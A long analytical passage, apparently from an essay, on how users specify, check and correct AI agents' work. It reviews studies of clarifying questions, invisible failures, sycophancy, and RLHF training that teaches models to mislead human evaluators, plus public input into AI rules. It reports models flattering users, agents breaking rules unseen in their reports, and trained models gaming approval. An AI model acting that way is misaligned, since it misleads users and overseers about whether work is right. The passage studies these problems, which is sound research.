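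The two forecasts therefore apply to different parts of the skill. Knowing which phrases a model responds to is becoming less useful, and people who never learned them have missed little. The ability to notice and explain what is unusual about one's own case should stay useful for longer. It is also the part closest to ordinary education. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the education level of Claude's responses tends to match that of the prompts, and they suggest that countries with more schooling may be better placed to benefit from AI. The match could be partly due to educated people asking harder questions, so it is weak evidence that they are better at asking.

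Inequality could also come from money. The Opus and Haiku agents in Project Deal differed in price as well as ability, and a person who can pay for the better model needs no special skill to benefit from it. Giving everyone a good model might therefore do more for fairness than teaching everyone to prompt, at least where users can explain what they want partly by answering the model's questions. Even so, a short interview misses things. One employee's agent in Project Deal bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

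## When the machine asks back

Lay people would not need to write a good specification themselves if AI systems routinely interviewed them to get one, as Claude did in Project Deal and as doctors do with patients. The school secretary never thought to mention the pupils' health records, but she could answer at once if her agent asked whether any folder was off limits.

The agent then needs the skill she lacks. It has to notice that something is missing, judge whether it matters, and ask while the answer can still help.

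### Why chatbots learned to answer

Early chatbots seldom asked questions. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) suggested that training caused this. Developers had paid annotators to compare responses to a single message. A clarifying question helps only once the user replies, so an annotator who sees only one exchange will tend to prefer an answer, even one based on a wrong guess. Annotators may also like long answers that cover every possibility, since they don't have to use the answers themselves.

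To test whether answering without asking did harm, the researchers had GPT-4 recommend films to a simulated user with up to four hidden preferences. Asking first brought no benefit in the first turn but led to better recommendations after the second, especially when the original request had revealed at most one preference. GPT-4 could recognise an incomplete request when told to look for one. Telling it to consider whether it had enough information barely changed its behaviour, but telling it to ask about important missing factors changed it a great deal. GPT-4 therefore failed to ask more from habit than inability. Newer models ask far more often, though very unevenly.

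### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask the user a question when the expected loss from a wrong guess exceeds the burden of asking. This can be written as pL > c, where p is the chance that the guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the burden of asking. That burden includes the time the user takes to reply. In *LHAW*, a test of how agents handle missing information, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) also count the work that stalls until the user answers and the trust an agent loses by asking too much.

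Suppose asking a question counts as a loss of 1. The secretary's agent estimates a 30% chance that it has misread "before Monday", and a misreading would mean a loss of 10. The expected loss from not asking is 3, so it should ask. Now suppose the agent estimates only a 2% chance that some folder is off limits, and opening such a folder would mean a loss of 40. The expected loss is 0.8, so it carries on without asking. If the true chance is 20%, the expected loss was 8, and the agent should have asked. It followed the rule correctly but with a bad estimate. Such underestimates are probably a large part of why agents in AM-Bench so rarely asked when a constraint was missing.

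Making the agent more cautious helps only up to a point. If it valued the loss at 100 instead of 40, it would ask about anything more than 1% likely, including the folder. But there may be fifty such possibilities, each with an expected loss of 0.8 at the original valuation. Each question counts as a loss of 1, so asking about all of them would lose 50 to avoid an expected loss of 40. One open question, such as "Is there anything I mustn't touch?", counts as a loss of only 1 and covers the whole list. However, it relies on the secretary to remember the health records unprompted, which the secretary didn't do when making the original request.

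The simple rule also assumes that the answer will improve the decision. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than AM-Bench, presents a method for training agents to ask questions. It gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller but would not help the agent choose. Asking about an arrival deadline might decide between the flights.

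### Agents with something missing

Pu and colleagues built LHAW from existing tests of three kinds of work: using online tools, doing office tasks in a simulated company, and repairing software. A language model split each task's instructions into pieces and rated how much each piece mattered and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers then removed one or two pieces and ran agents on what was left. They discarded versions where the cut created a different task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users".

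Of the 285 versions kept, 121 made agents fail every time, 94 gave mixed results, and 70 did no harm because agents reliably filled in what was missing. A good agent would therefore ask often, but not always. Agents could put questions to a simulated user, who answered only questions about the missing pieces and otherwise told the agents to use their best judgment.

| Model | Asked: tools | Asked: office | Asked: software | Success with full request | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed |
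|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 87 | 81 | 100 | 42 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 48 | – | 100 | 47 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 79 | 11 | 87 | 39 | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 18 | 12 | 100 | 46 | 72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 32 | 0 | 93 | 44 | 65 |

All figures are percentages. The last three columns cover the tool tasks and count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts worked. This overstates how well the agents would do for most users, who would try only once. The scores of 100 occur because the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve with full instructions.

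Asking questions helped Opus 4.5 recover more than half of the performance it had lost to missing information, but no model recovered all of it on these tasks. Asking more often did not guarantee better results. GPT-5.2 asked questions almost every time but still scored lower than Opus 4.5, and a language model that reviewed the conversations judged that GPT-5.2 had asked needlessly in 38% of the runs where it asked anything. On software repair, though, asking questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score with full instructions.

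"Constraint" means different things in LHAW and AM-Bench, so their results on missing constraints only appear to conflict. In LHAW, the chance to ask raised Opus 4.5's success on tool tasks with a missing constraint from 36.7% to 77.5%. But a constraint there is often a detail the agent needs to produce the right result, such as whether the "top" customers are those who spend the most or those who order most often. An agent can see that it lacks such a detail. AM-Bench also removed prohibitions, whose absence an agent does not notice in the same way. The good results in LHAW therefore give little indication of whether an agent would ask about the health records.

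### Early and late answers

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used 84 of LHAW's incomplete tasks to study how much an answer helps at different points in a task. After 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the task normally takes, they inserted a message from the user that supplied the missing detail, as if the user had just remembered it. The agents could not ask for it themselves. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

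| When the agent got the detail | Goal, tools | Data source, tools | Goal, software | Constraint, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 57 | 83 | 81 |
| 10% | 78 | 46 | 86 | 81 |
| 30% | 50 | 36 | 81 | 74 |
| 50% | 44 | 36 | 67 | 74 |
| 70% | 39 | 32 | 81 | 74 |
| 90% | 39 | 25 | 71 | 68 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 46 | 56 |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal early was nearly as good as having it from the start, but learning it 70% of the way through no longer helped. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to how much of the work already depends on the missing detail. In their model, V(t) ≤ V(0)(1 − C(t)), where V(t) is the value of an answer at time t and C(t) is the share of steps so far that depended on the detail. If an answer would have been worth 40 points at the start and three quarters of the steps so far have depended on it, it is now worth at most 10.

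This assumes that the agent cannot undo its steps. An agent can usually rewrite a program, which may be why late answers kept much of their value in software repair. The results do not support the abstract's claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. In software repair, even a constraint supplied 90% of the way through raised success from 56% to 68%. The samples are also small, with 18 to 31 task-model pairs per column. In the office tasks, timing had no clear effect, largely because agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions.

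Agents did not ask early when left to themselves. In 300 further sessions on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. But Sonnet succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, so success depends on more than when and how often an agent asks.

An agent that asks at the first step may also ask for something it could have looked up. The secretary would be annoyed by a question whose answer is in her handover note. It seems best for an agent to look around briefly without changing anything, then ask what the goal is before it moves any messages.

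### Training models to ask

An agent with a bad estimate of what it doesn't know could learn a better one from its mistakes. CLEAT does this by running the agent several times from the same point in a practice conversation, with the same hidden user goal. In some runs the agent continues normally, and in others it first gets the answer to one particular question. If the average score is 0.5 when it continues normally and 0.8 when it first learns the arrival deadline, the question about the deadline was worth 0.3.

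A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict this value, and the agent learns from the same runs. The comparison has to be repeated throughout training because the agent keeps changing. Questions become more valuable if it gets better at using answers, and less valuable if it gets better at managing without them. In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value, and the agent asks it only if that value is above zero.

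Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in this way. On a test that mixes vague and complete instructions, the trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones. It correctly judged whether a question was needed in 83.95% of all cases, up from 65.74% before training. An untrained model more than three times its size scored 70.06%. The trained agent recovered 67.58% of the missing details, weighted by importance, up from 54.26%.

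Training also seems to help agents interpret answers that are not in the expected form. When a simulated traveller asked for "the same airline logo on every plane", the untrained agent copied the phrase into a faulty search, while the trained one found flights on a single airline. This matters for lay users, who are likely to answer in their own words.

Two features of the method limit how much it can help the secretary. The controller chooses from at most six possible questions, which another model draws up from the conversation in many tasks. If none of them covers the health records, even a good controller cannot prompt the agent to ask about them. Where a test sets no penalty for asking a question, the training applies none either, although answering takes a real user time and effort. Even after training, the agent resolved every missing point in only 34.87% of tasks on another test.

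### The people in these tests are not people

All of this evidence comes from simulated users or scripted answers. The simulated user in LHAW always has the missing fact, gives it truthfully and never loses interest. Gulati and colleagues supplied the right answer without being asked. CLEAT's researchers acknowledge that it has not been tried on real users.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *PersonaChatBench* how much can depend on the simulated user. They gave 20 current models 806 tasks in areas such as health, coding and travel, and varied the simulated user's character. Each simulated user followed a private card with a personality and a few needs, such as plain language or a short recap, and could voice those needs or leave them unsaid.

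OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna played the travellers in nearly all of the travel conversations. A sceptical traveller who liked comparisons voiced 98.7% of the needs on the card, while a terse one, the "concise planner", voiced 8.6%. A real person who prefers short messages might well say less, but nobody knows whether 8.6% is realistic. With Luna, between 186 and 294 of the 360 planned conversations with travellers who had a card contained a need that could be scored, depending on the assistant. When GPT-5.6 Sol played the travellers for one assistant, all 360 did. That run also used a different judge, so the switch to Sol may not account for all of this large difference.

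Deng and colleagues checked their simulated users, and about 96% of conversations passed in the five areas where the check produced a verdict. But the check covers only contradictions and invented facts. It explicitly does not count an unvoiced preference as an error, so a simulated traveller who says almost nothing can easily pass. Asking questions looks unnecessary if the simulated user is talkative, and extremely valuable if it stays silent until asked and then answers perfectly. The measured benefit of asking therefore depends partly on how talkative the researchers make the simulated user, a choice that has little to do with real people.

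Some findings depend less on that choice. In the health tasks, all 20 models covered more of the questions a consultation should include when the patient was well informed and forthcoming than when the patient was a private, hurried novice. GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 out of 100 for meeting the needs that patients voiced, but only 41.0 for covering those questions, so it was much worse at finding out what patients had not said.

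### Would people put up with it?

The most obvious objection is that people get tired of questions. If each question drove away one user in twenty, ten questions would drive away 40%. In PersonaChatBench's customer service tasks, one simulated customer gave up early. When the agent had to refuse a request and then take a callback number for a manager, that customer often left before this was done, and completion fell from 71.6% to 47.7%. Herlihy and colleagues cite older studies in which people answered clarifying questions from search engines, but admit that their own method assumes users are willing and able to reply.

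Agents can ask fewer questions when a user's time is scarce. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions, and in others that the user was a busy executive. With the busy executive, the agent asked 124 questions over 300 runs instead of 266, and the improvement in partly completed work was 16.7 points instead of 25.6. It kept about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions. The secretary might prefer fewer questions too, at least for gaps where a mistake is easy to fix.

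The worry that questions steer people is harder to answer. None of these studies measured whether they do, but the evidence on preference reversals gives good reason to expect it. Not asking is no more neutral, though. An agent that silently archives the secretary's newsletters has steered her further than a question would, and she may never find out. The risk of steering her by asking is also small when she already has a definite answer.

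Questions help least when people don't yet know what they want. LHAW can't show how much this matters because its simulated user always has an answer. The findings on timing add a problem, because an agent benefits most from learning the goal at the start, when the user is least likely to have settled on one. Showing the user something small early on, such as the newsletters themselves, may avoid this problem.

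Sometimes the right response is to leave the decision open, and a test may give no credit for that. In one of Deng and colleagues' travel tasks, the traveller asked to keep a rental car provisional. Gemini 3.7 recorded the choice anyway and got full marks for the task but none for meeting the traveller's needs. Kimi K3 checked with the traveller first and got full marks for both. In another task, GPT-6 Luna let the traveller put off the choice, which met the traveller's stated needs but scored zero on the task. A developer who trained a model on the task score alone would reward recording the choice without asking as much as checking first, and would teach the model not to let the traveller put off a choice.

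## Whether users can tell that they got what they meant

Leaving things out of a request, or failing to ask about them, does less harm if the user can look at the result and reject it. People might then not need to specify a task in advance. The school secretary cannot state a rule for which messages are urgent, but she can sort a pile of them correctly. She might also be able to tell whether a finished inbox is right. The agent could keep producing versions until she accepts one.

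How well this works depends on how often she accepts a wrong version. Suppose each version has a chance p of being right, she always accepts a right one, and she accepts a wrong one with probability f. The version she ends up with is right with probability p/(p + (1 − p)f). If p is 30% and she accepts one wrong version in twenty, she ends up with a right one 90% of the time. If she accepts half of the wrong versions, she is still satisfied every time, but she ends up with a right one only 46% of the time.

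For f to be low, she must be able to inspect the part of the result that matters, know enough to judge it, and actually look. She must also like results because they are right.

### What users can see and judge

Users can inspect only what the agent shows them, and the finished reports in AM-Bench did not always reveal which agents had broken the rules. Other faults take time to appear. The secretary may not find out that the agent archived an important letter until the parent rings to ask about it.

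Even when users can see everything, they may not know enough to judge it. Participants in the Oxford trial often failed to adopt the chatbot's correct suggestions. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes novices who used a language model to fix machine-learning programs. Those given a highly sycophantic model, one that tended to tell them what they wanted to hear, relied on it too much and did poorly. Most users said they had not noticed the sycophancy.

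People with relevant experience also make many mistakes when time is short. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid ten students who knew Python to judge whether a model's programs were correct. The students had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own test cases, and earned more for correct verdicts, but they still misjudged 31.3% of the programs. In a pilot study, they had written only 2.4 tests per program on average, all with simple inputs, and a faulty program can easily pass such tests. Another 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. They were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

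### Failures that nobody mentions

If people usually recognised bad results, they would presumably complain about many of them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for such complaints in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They removed immediate refusals and attempts to misuse the model, then randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations. Three newer models tagged each turn for signs such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Claude Opus 4.6 then used only these tags to decide whether each conversation had failed and how. GPT-5.4 agreed with its verdicts in 94% of cases.

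By this method, 63% of the conversations contained a failure. Users reacted openly to 12% of the failures, for example by correcting the model or repeating the request. Another 79% were "invisible", meaning the user gave no sign of a problem, and 9% were a mixture. Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into the kinds below, plus a catch-all category used for only ten conversations. The examples are imaginary.

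| Kind of failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user stops writing with the goal unmet | The secretary gets instructions for the wrong mail program and closes the window |
| Silent mismatch | The model plausibly answers a question the user did not mean | She asks how to sort old mail and gets advice on answering new mail |
| Confidence trap | The model states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it | She learns, wrongly, that she can always recover deleted mail |
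| Drift | The conversation loses touch with the original goal | A chat about one folder turns into a plan for the whole office |
| Partial recovery | The user or the model fixes only part of an error | A filter now catches newsletters but still hides some letters |
| Death spiral | The user keeps correcting, and the model keeps giving much the same answer | She rejects the same filter four times |
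| Contradiction unravel | The model reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it | Archived mail first counts towards her storage limit, then does not |

The first three kinds were the most common, and each of them alone outnumbered all the visible failures.

Users may have noticed some of the 79% of failures classed as invisible. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, and so had no chance to react in writing. Among conversations with several user messages, the invisible share is 50%. A walkaway is also ambiguous, because someone who closes the window may have recognised that the answer was bad. Confidence-trap cases are better evidence that people cannot tell, because the user accepts the false statement and may build on it.

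Because the models in WildChat are old, Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of its single-message requests to four newer models, two from Anthropic (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1). The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Opus judged models of roughly its own ability, including itself, so it may have missed some errors. The vast majority of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user was present to react.

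According to the tags, Sonnet went ahead without clarifying the request in 21.7% of cases, compared with 39.5% for the original models, and made fewer silent assumptions. But it delivered more than the user had asked for in 27.9% of cases, up from 17.2%. Longer answers give users more to check, so a lower failure rate does not necessarily make the remaining failures easier to spot.

### Why people leave instead of correcting

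Recognising a bad result helps little if the user does nothing about it. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about chats that had gone wrong. Eleven used chatbots for complex work at technology companies or universities. The other five, who included schoolteachers, retired people and household helpers, mostly used them for simpler tasks such as general questions and language learning.

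The inexperienced users were especially likely to abandon a chat, because they did not know that they could correct the model. One said of giving feedback, "I didn't know it was possible", and another said that ChatGPT had never asked for any. Their problem was more basic than not knowing how to write a good prompt, since they treated the first answer as the only one available.

Experienced users knew they could reply but often decided it was not worth the trouble. Instead, they repeated the request, started a new chat, switched to another model or finished the job by hand. Sharma and colleagues trace this to four barriers. First, the model drifts from the goal, and the user gets tired of restating it. Second, checking the answer takes too long, so the user skims it, which one participant called "more of a gut check". Third, the user cannot put into words what is wrong. Fourth, the user says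 too little for the model to act on, such as "try again".

The difficulty of explaining what is wrong most weakens the case that users can recognize what they want instead of specifying it. A user who knows only that a draft is wrong must either describe the fault, which is a form of specification, or ask for another draft without saying what to change. The beginning programmers studied by Nguyen and colleagues often got stuck this way, even though they learned immediately whether each program worked.

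Sharma and colleagues also built a chat interface that makes correction easier. Users could attach comments to particular passages, compare versions side by side, and get help turning a vague reaction into an instruction. Twenty people did one writing task with it and another with ChatGPT. With the new interface, 58% of their feedback referred to the goal, compared with 32% with ChatGPT, and 91% said specifically what to change, compared with 66%. Their wording was not significantly clearer, and they were about equally satisfied with the finished texts. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. All of them already knew how to use chatbots, so the test did not include newcomers, who might gain most from an invitation to correct the model.

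### Liking an answer because it agrees

A user who inspects a result carefully may still approve of it for the wrong reason. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on this with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. It also compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In a set of disputes from an online forum whose members had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

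In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. The model endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the rest had done. On a seven-point scale, the people it endorsed were about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Across the experiments, participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

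Nobody knows who was at fault in those 800 conflicts, so the experiment does not show that people prefer false answers. It also compared endorsement with disapproval, which most people dislike. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral model that presented several points of view. In that study, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, all unlabelled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

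This choice may not be a mistake, since someone who wants sympathy and gets it has got what they wanted. But it does not match what people say they want from AI. Ibrahim and colleagues asked a different group of 228 people what support they would value, and the group rated understanding and validation as much less important from a chatbot than from someone close to them. The choice may also harm users in ways they cannot see at the time. In a three-week study with 1,364 participants, people who used the sycophantic model found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral model did, but reported slightly lower satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Any one user would find a difference that small very hard to notice or to trace to a chatbot.

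The best evidence on accuracy comes from *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), which gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions to make it more or less sycophantic, then tested whether it kept to correct answers when a user repeatedly argued for wrong ones. The model ended up right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% with the most sycophantic instructions.

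When 200 people discussed policy questions with these versions, they were less satisfied with the accurate one than with the default (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trusted it less. The policy questions had no right answers, and the instructions to put accuracy first may also have made the model sound colder, so people were not knowingly choosing errors. Still, they rated the most sycophantic version, which nearly always gave way to pressure, about as highly as the default, which did so only some of the time. In a second study, 198 people got feedback from one of the versions on emails they had written, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

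### How approval becomes a goal

Users' approval matters beyond their own conversations because developers use it to train models. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, called the reward model, learns from people's comparisons of responses to predict which ones they will prefer. The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Training therefore favors responses that people are likely to approve of, which are the ones they want only if they can tell whether a response gives them what they meant.

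*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that comparing two responses cannot fully separate "better" from "more agreeable", however many comparisons a developer collects. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in a set of Anthropic's comparison data that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

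Training can turn people's slight preference for an answer into a strong tendency for the model to give it. Suppose people compare an answer that confirms a user's mistake with one that corrects it. Three in ten recognise the mistake and choose the correction, and 80% of the others choose the confirmation, so people choose the confirmation in 56% of comparisons. In the standard mathematics of RLHF, training multiplies the odds that the model gives this answer by (0.56/0.44)^(1/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the model gave each answer half the time before training, it will confirm the mistake 92% of the time afterwards.

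If six in ten people recognised the mistake, the confirmation would win only 32% of the comparisons, and the same training would almost eliminate it. RLHF can therefore remove the errors that most raters notice while reinforcing the ones that most of them miss. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a change to the training that would let developers stop agreement from increasing while otherwise altering the model as little as possible.

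Wen and colleagues' experiment seemed to show the damage directly. After they trained models on predicted approval, people approved of the models' programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the story task, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model had not seen the stories at all. When they repeated one version of the story task with a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Without the full stories, the newer model learned very little. They did not repeat the tests with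 human judges or rerun the programming experiment, though they found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems too.

The correction suggests that training on approval works much better when whoever approves has the information needed to judge. Developers can give that information, and enough time, to the people they pay to compare responses, but not to ordinary users, whose ratings and return visits also feed into training. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has rewarded commercial models for misleading people. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

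Users who say nothing can also affect training. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis that found feedback in fewer than 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. A developer who counted every conversation without a complaint as a success would miscount most of the failures in WildChat. The secretary would add to the problem by giving a thumbs-up to a tidy inbox after the agent had read the health records.

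### Results that are easy to check

In many everyday tasks, users can tell whether they got what they meant. Someone who asks for a web page with a sign-up button can click the button, and someone who asks for a train ticket can read the name, date and destination on the booking. They know what they need, and they have a reason to check because they are about to use the result. Friendly wording is unlikely to make them accept a ticket for the wrong day. In these cases, users' approval is also a good signal for training.

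Potts and Sudhof's data fit this. Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where a program often plainly fails to run, although many of the users were probably experts ready to argue with the model. Silent mismatches were most strongly associated with creative writing, where a competent text can fail to match what the user meant without containing anything clearly wrong.

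Even easy checks cover only part of the result. The sign-up button may work while the page exposes the addresses of everyone who uses it. The ticket may be for the right train but cost twice as much as a ticket for the next train. If it is non-refundable, the buyer needs to spot a wrong date before the agent pays. Users can rely on recognizing what they want, instead of specifying it, only while they can still change the result, so it helps if the agent shows its plan before any step it cannot undo.

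A plan can also reveal constraints that users forgot to state. The secretary never thought to put the health records off limits, but she would probably object at once if she saw them on a short list of folders the agent was about to open. She would be much less likely to notice them on a list of two hundred.

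## Asking the public to write rules for AI behaviour

By showing the school secretary a short list of folders, the agent gives the secretary a chance to protect the health records. But the pupils' families never see that list, and parents have no say in whether the agent archives their letters. Rules about what any email agent may do with other people's messages therefore have to come from outside this exchange, and the staff of a few companies now write most of them.

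A rule for everyone can be harder to write than a request because it applies to millions of conversations that the people writing it will never read, including those of people who disagree with it. The secretary, by comparison, can correct her own agent on Monday. A rule is also easier to write in one respect, since it doesn't require knowing about Anna Bergman or the head teacher's remark in the corridor, only having a view on what should happen in a certain kind of case.

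### Four ways to ask

Developers and researchers ask the public about AI behaviour in roughly four ways, which differ most in how much people have to put into words.

| Method | What people do | What they must put into words | What the organiser has already settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Rank several responses to the same prompt | Nothing | The prompts and the responses |
| Rating | Score principles that somebody else wrote | Nothing, though they must read the wording as its author meant it | The principles and their wording |
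| Writing | State what a good response should do or avoid | A standard, for one case or for all cases | The cases, and which answers count as usable |
| Deliberating | Learn, argue and approve a joint text | Reasons that might persuade others, and wording the others can accept | The question, the experts and the timetable |

Choosing between responses requires the least from people, and RLHF relies on it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that a choice does not show why someone preferred a response, how strongly, or whether they were thinking of their own taste or the public good. People also cannot use a choice to ask for something that none of the responses offers.

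The two researchers analysed a survey called PRISM to see what people ask for in their own words. In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote two to five sentences of principles that an AI should always follow. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted to hear unpopular views. A model answering a question about a disputed medical treatment could easily satisfy one of these groups and annoy the other two. People also disagreed outright about how human a model should seem and how strict its safeguards should be.

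Readers did not always agree on what an answer asked for. Two people independently sorted a tenth of the answers by the values they expressed, and their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The low percentages partly reflect the method. The average answer was 40 words long, and someone who writes 40 words about honesty may still care about privacy. People are much more likely to agree with a principle they are shown than to suggest it themselves. In a Swiss survey of 734 people, described in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 90% agreed with a rule the organisers had written, that AI systems should always tell users when they are dealing with a machine.

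One of Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's findings is more encouraging about lay people's ability to specify how AI should behave. Many respondents, unprompted, distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do if a user requests it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* is based on the same distinction, which these respondents drew without any training in writing such documents.

### Two earlier experiments

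The best-known early attempt was Collective Constitutional AI in 2023. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic's researchers merged similar statements, reworded them to suit the training method and trained a model on the result. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a step towards more democratic training, but notes that the method is a kind of majority rule.

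*What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes moral graph elicitation, a method meant to avoid counting votes for slogans. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about divisive cases, such as a girl asking for advice about an abortion. It turned each person's answers into a value, written as a short description of what they thought an adviser should pay attention to. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser for that case. The researchers drew the results as a graph, with arrows running from each value to the one that people thought wiser. About 89% of participants considered the final graph fair even if their own value did not come out on top.

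The interview spared people much of the work of putting things into words, as Claude's interviews did in Project Deal. Neither experiment seems to have changed ordinary practice much. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that companies have explored public input without meaningfully adopting it.

### A thousand people write criteria

The largest recent collection of rules in lay people's own words is *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset OpenAI released in January 2026. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria.

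Writing a criterion for one case is easier than writing a principle for every case, because people can react to the prompt and the four responses. Some entries were still unusable. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove those that ignored the instructions ("I like this"), had no clear meaning ("No resignation form updated,") or had little to do with the prompt. They also removed criteria that seemed to contradict themselves, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side".

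That last criterion may be less confused than it looks. The person who wrote it could have wanted the AI to set out both sides fairly and then say which is stronger. One of the criteria that survived for the basic income prompt describes almost exactly that kind of response. A clarifying question would have settled this, but the study provided no way to ask one.

After cleaning, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained, with an average of 15.4 criteria and 16.7 participants per prompt. If six of the 15.4 criteria were ready-made, people wrote about nine usable criteria for every seventeen participants. Writing was optional, so those who wrote none may still have had something to say.

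Hitzig and colleagues published the criteria in two forms. The full version keeps every usable criterion, including ones that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary and another is to include the relevant Islamic context. The core version has at most four criteria per prompt. To make it, a language model and human reviewers rewrote every criterion as a positive instruction, merged overlapping ones, and picked the highest-rated ones that were compatible with each other.

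### Adding up the ratings

To compare responses, Hitzig and colleagues turned the full list of criteria into a score. Each criterion that a response satisfies contributes

r × n^(1/4)

where r is the average rating and n is the number of people who rated it. Suppose sixteen people give a criterion an average of +6. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a response that satisfies it gains 12 points. A criterion that one person wrote and rated +9 adds 9 points, because the fourth root of 1 is 1. If a third criterion has an average of −3 from sixteen people, a response that does what it describes loses 6. The best possible total is 21, so a response that satisfies the first and third criteria but not the second scores (12 − 6)/21, or 0.29.

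The fourth root is a compromise between averaging the ratings and adding them up. With averages, the lone author would have beaten the sixteen by 9 to 6, and with sums, the sixteen would have won by 96 to 9. Under the rule the researchers chose, it takes sixteen people at +5 to match one person at +10. That gives individuals a lot of weight, especially since participants never saw each other's written criteria and so could not vote them down. Hitzig and colleagues say there is no single correct way to combine preferences, and they published the raw data so that others could try different rules.

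Averaging also hides conflict, because the score leaves out the rules people disagree about most. If eight people rate a criterion +10 and eight rate it −10, it contributes nothing, just like a criterion nobody cares about.

The researchers tested the scores on new responses to 140 of the prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. For each prompt, people ranked the crowd's favourite response from the first study, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. When two responses had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

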